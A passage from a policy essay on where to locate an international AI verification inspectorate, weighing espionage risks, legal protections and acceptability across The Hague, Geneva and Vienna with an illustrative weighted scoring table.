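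Acceptability and good counterintelligence therefore conflict, at least among these three cities. The founders could reduce the conflict by requiring the host to warn the inspectorate of every threat, whichever state it comes from. Some conflict would remain, because nobody outside the host's counterintelligence service would know if it withheld a warning.

### What a quieter city would cost

The inspectorate could avoid all three cities and settle somewhere with few diplomats. An intelligence officer posted to another organisation would then have no reason to be in town. He could not meet an inspector's translator at a reception for the World Health Organization, and if he drove out to see her, people might notice him.

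Small states would struggle to follow an inspectorate based in a town where they have no mission. A country with three diplomats in Geneva can send one of them across the city to a new organisation's meetings, but in such a town it would have to open an office or fly someone in. Many governments would probably do neither, so larger states would dominate the discussions even more than they already do.

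Specialists would be harder to recruit as well. People refuse posts over schools and jobs for spouses, which are among AMLA's criteria, however minor these seem beside espionage. The inspectorate would need engineers who can earn far more at AI companies. It would also want experienced inspectors, many of whom live near Vienna or The Hague. If it had to fill technical posts with less capable people, its inspections would be worse even if spies stole nothing.

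The protection would also fade. Member states that wanted to influence the inspectorate would open permanent missions near it, and some would post intelligence officers there under diplomatic cover. If 60 states opened missions with five staff each, the town would have 300 new diplomats and technicians, all there because of the inspectorate. In Vienna, the intelligence officers would have to divide their time between the inspectorate and other targets, such as the IAEA and the OSCE.

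Some intelligence officers, like the Russian team that targeted the OPCW, would not need a diplomatic mission. Local police in a quiet town might be slower to recognise such a team than the Dutch services were in The Hague.

A new seat does offer one lasting advantage, because the host could limit the size of missions before any existed. Imposing a limit would be much harder in Geneva, where missions are already staffed. The 1999 questionnaire asked candidates whether they limited the number of people at permanent missions, probably because its drafters saw such limits as a drawback. For an inspectorate with valuable secrets, a limit that applied equally to every state could count in a host's favour.

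### What to ask of a host

The founders will have most bargaining power while cities are still competing, so they should get promises from the bidders then and write the winner's into the headquarters agreement. The OPCW's founders did this for offices and tax, with a resolution that based the headquarters agreement on the commitments in the Dutch bid. AMLA's agreement was to be signed before the authority took up its seat. An AI inspectorate could get five commitments on espionage in the same way.

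1. **An offence that covers spying on the inspectorate.** It should be in force before the first confidential file arrives, and it should apply to every foreign state, including the host's allies. Prosecutors should not have to show harm to the host. The Dutch law comes closest, although it covers only the organisation's security. Austria's bill would meet this condition if parliament keeps section 319a, and Switzerland would have to clarify its law.

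2. **Power to refuse or remove delegates.** Austria's agreement with the IAEA gives it no express right to turn away a delegate whom another country has expelled as a spy. A new agreement could allow refusal on a few listed grounds, with a decision within, say, two weeks. The state concerned could send someone else, so it would keep its seat in the meeting. Without a review by other member states, the host could use the power to keep out delegates whose politics it disliked.

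3. **A protection unit with its own budget.** At about 21 people for each officer followed day and night, a unit of 60 could follow two and still have 18 people to train staff, check tips and look for listening equipment. At an assumed €100,000 per person, it would cost €6 million a year, which is modest beside the €34 million that the average organisation brings to Vienna. A separate budget matters because a service under pressure from terrorism would otherwise move these people to other work.

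4. **Prompt warnings.** The host should tell a named security officer at the inspectorate about any threat to it, without necessarily revealing the source. A host may want to delay a warning so that it can catch the spies in the act, so the agreement should set a maximum delay and let the inspectorate disconnect its most sensitive systems in the meantime.

5. **Limits on the host's own collection.** A ban on intercepting official communications is already normal. The agreement could extend it to information that the host receives from partner services, and require deletion of any inspectorate data that the host picks up while intercepting cables. An independent oversight body with access to the service's files should then report to the member states every year. After the Crypto AG affair, a promise from the foreign ministry alone would not be enough.

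The last commitment is the hardest to enforce, because an overseer cannot find a file that the service keeps secret from it. The second could also cause serious disputes, since Russia or China would be unlikely to accept the host's word that a delegate it had refused was a spy.

A practical test could make up for some of the missing public evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recommends red-teaming, in which people play an adversary, to find ways states might evade verification. The founders could test the seat in the same way by hiring a team to approach staff and try to reach the wireless network from the car park, then seeing whether the host noticed. The host would have to agree in principle without knowing the date, and a good result would show only that it can stop that kind of team.

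The inspectorate also needs some way to leave if the host breaks its promises. The Dutch offer to the OPCW applied only if the organisation stayed in The Hague throughout its existence, and the preamble of the OPCW's *Headquarters Agreement* cites the chemical-weapons treaty as the basis for choosing The Hague. Such terms suit the host, so the founders of an AI inspectorate could instead leave the city's name out of the treaty and review the seat after ten years. Moving would still be slow and expensive, so a threat to leave would be believable only after a serious failure.

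### Splitting the inspectorate between two sites

Delegates do not need to meet in the building that holds the models and the informants' names, so the inspectorate could put its council, translators and press staff in Geneva or Vienna and keep its technical work elsewhere. An intelligence officer at a diplomatic mission in either city could still learn negotiating positions, but would rarely meet anyone who had seen an inspection file.

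*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies similar reasoning within one country. It suggests that people developing verification tools could work outside a central AI project, with less demanding security clearances, because their tools are less sensitive than the models. An American national laboratory such as Sandia could house these developers. An international inspectorate would have to divide its work differently, since its own technical staff might hold copies of models, and China would be very unlikely to send its models to an American government laboratory.

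A military base would be easy to guard, but the host would have reason to restrict foreign staff there to protect its own secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against putting AI data centres on sensitive military sites because inspections could expose unrelated secrets. If the inspectorate's laboratory were on a base with such restrictions, its foreign staff would depend on the host's army for access to their own files. A separate civilian building with armed guards would be less awkward.

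The Dutch offer to the OPCW already allowed some technical work to be separated from the headquarters. The Prins Maurits Laboratory, part of the independent Dutch research organisation TNO, could analyse samples and calibrate inspection equipment for the inspectorate. The laboratory is in Rijswijk, next to The Hague, according to Overheid.nl. Both sites would have the same host and security service, and a spy could travel between them in minutes, so the separation would help only by letting fewer people into the laboratory.

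Splitting the inspectorate between two countries could combine their strengths. Small states could use their existing missions in Geneva to deal with a political office there, while a technical site near The Hague would have the best legal protection and the most capable security services. Officials from The Hague, Geneva and Vienna have some experience of working together, and a joint delegation visited the OPCW in 2013 to discuss closer cooperation among the three cities (OPCW, 2013). But the split would put the most valuable files in the Netherlands, the host country that China may trust least.

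Every split also means that people and information have to move between the sites. The council cannot decide on a violation without a report, and even a summary can reveal which laboratory the inspectors suspect. Senior managers would travel between the sites with laptops. The inspectorate could send short findings to the political office and let delegates read the evidence only at the technical site, but some delegates would remember enough to report home. The arrangement would protect models very well, because nobody needs to carry a copy of one to a council meeting, but it would give much less protection to inspection plans that the council has to approve.

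### Scoring the three cities

The example below shows how much the result depends on the method. The scores, from 0 to 10, are illustrative judgements based on the published evidence, and another author could fairly change most of them by a point or two.

| Criterion | The Hague | Geneva | Vienna today | Vienna with the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law against spying on the inspectorate | 8 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
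| Capability of the security services | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Acceptable to the United States and China | 4 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Permanent missions already there | 5 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Inspection expertise nearby | 8 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

Let P be the average of the two protection scores, law and security services, and O the average of the other three. If protection has weight w, a city's total is T = w × P + (1 − w) × O. The Hague has a P of 8 and an O of 5.7. Vienna has the highest O, at 8.0, but its P is only 3.5 today.

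| Weight of protection | The Hague | Geneva | Vienna today | Vienna with the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.1 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| 40% | 6.6 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 7.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.8 |

Under present Austrian law, Vienna ranks first if protection is weighted below about 34 per cent, and The Hague ranks first above that. If the bill amending the criminal code passes, the threshold rises to about 54 per cent, even though the bill would not give the DSN any more surveillance officers.

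A weighted total lets other advantages make up for poor protection. If counterintelligence counts for 20 per cent, Vienna wins today because it has many missions and experienced inspectors, even though Austrian law contains no specific offence of spying on the inspectorate. The founders could instead exclude any city that falls below a minimum standard of protection and compare the rest on the other criteria.

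If P must be at least 5, only The Hague qualifies today. Once the bill passes, Vienna's P rises to 6, so it qualifies and wins on the other criteria. But if the law and the security services must each score at least 5, Vienna still fails because of the DSN, and The Hague remains the only candidate. If the two scores were averaged, a high score for the new law would offset the low score of the DSN, which has to find the spies.

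The founders would probably need a minimum score for acceptability too, since the agreement would collapse if the United States or China refused the seat. If that minimum is also 5, The Hague would no longer qualify, leaving none of the three cities eligible today. If the bill passed, Vienna would qualify only if the founders averaged its scores for law and capability.

A minimum score can exclude a city over a single doubtful point. It would be fairer to set conditions that a host either meets or does not, such as having an espionage offence in force and a protection unit with a signed budget. Austria could meet the first condition as early as February 2027 and the second whenever it chose to fund the unit. The Netherlands would have a harder problem, because it is a NATO member and passing a law would not make China trust it.
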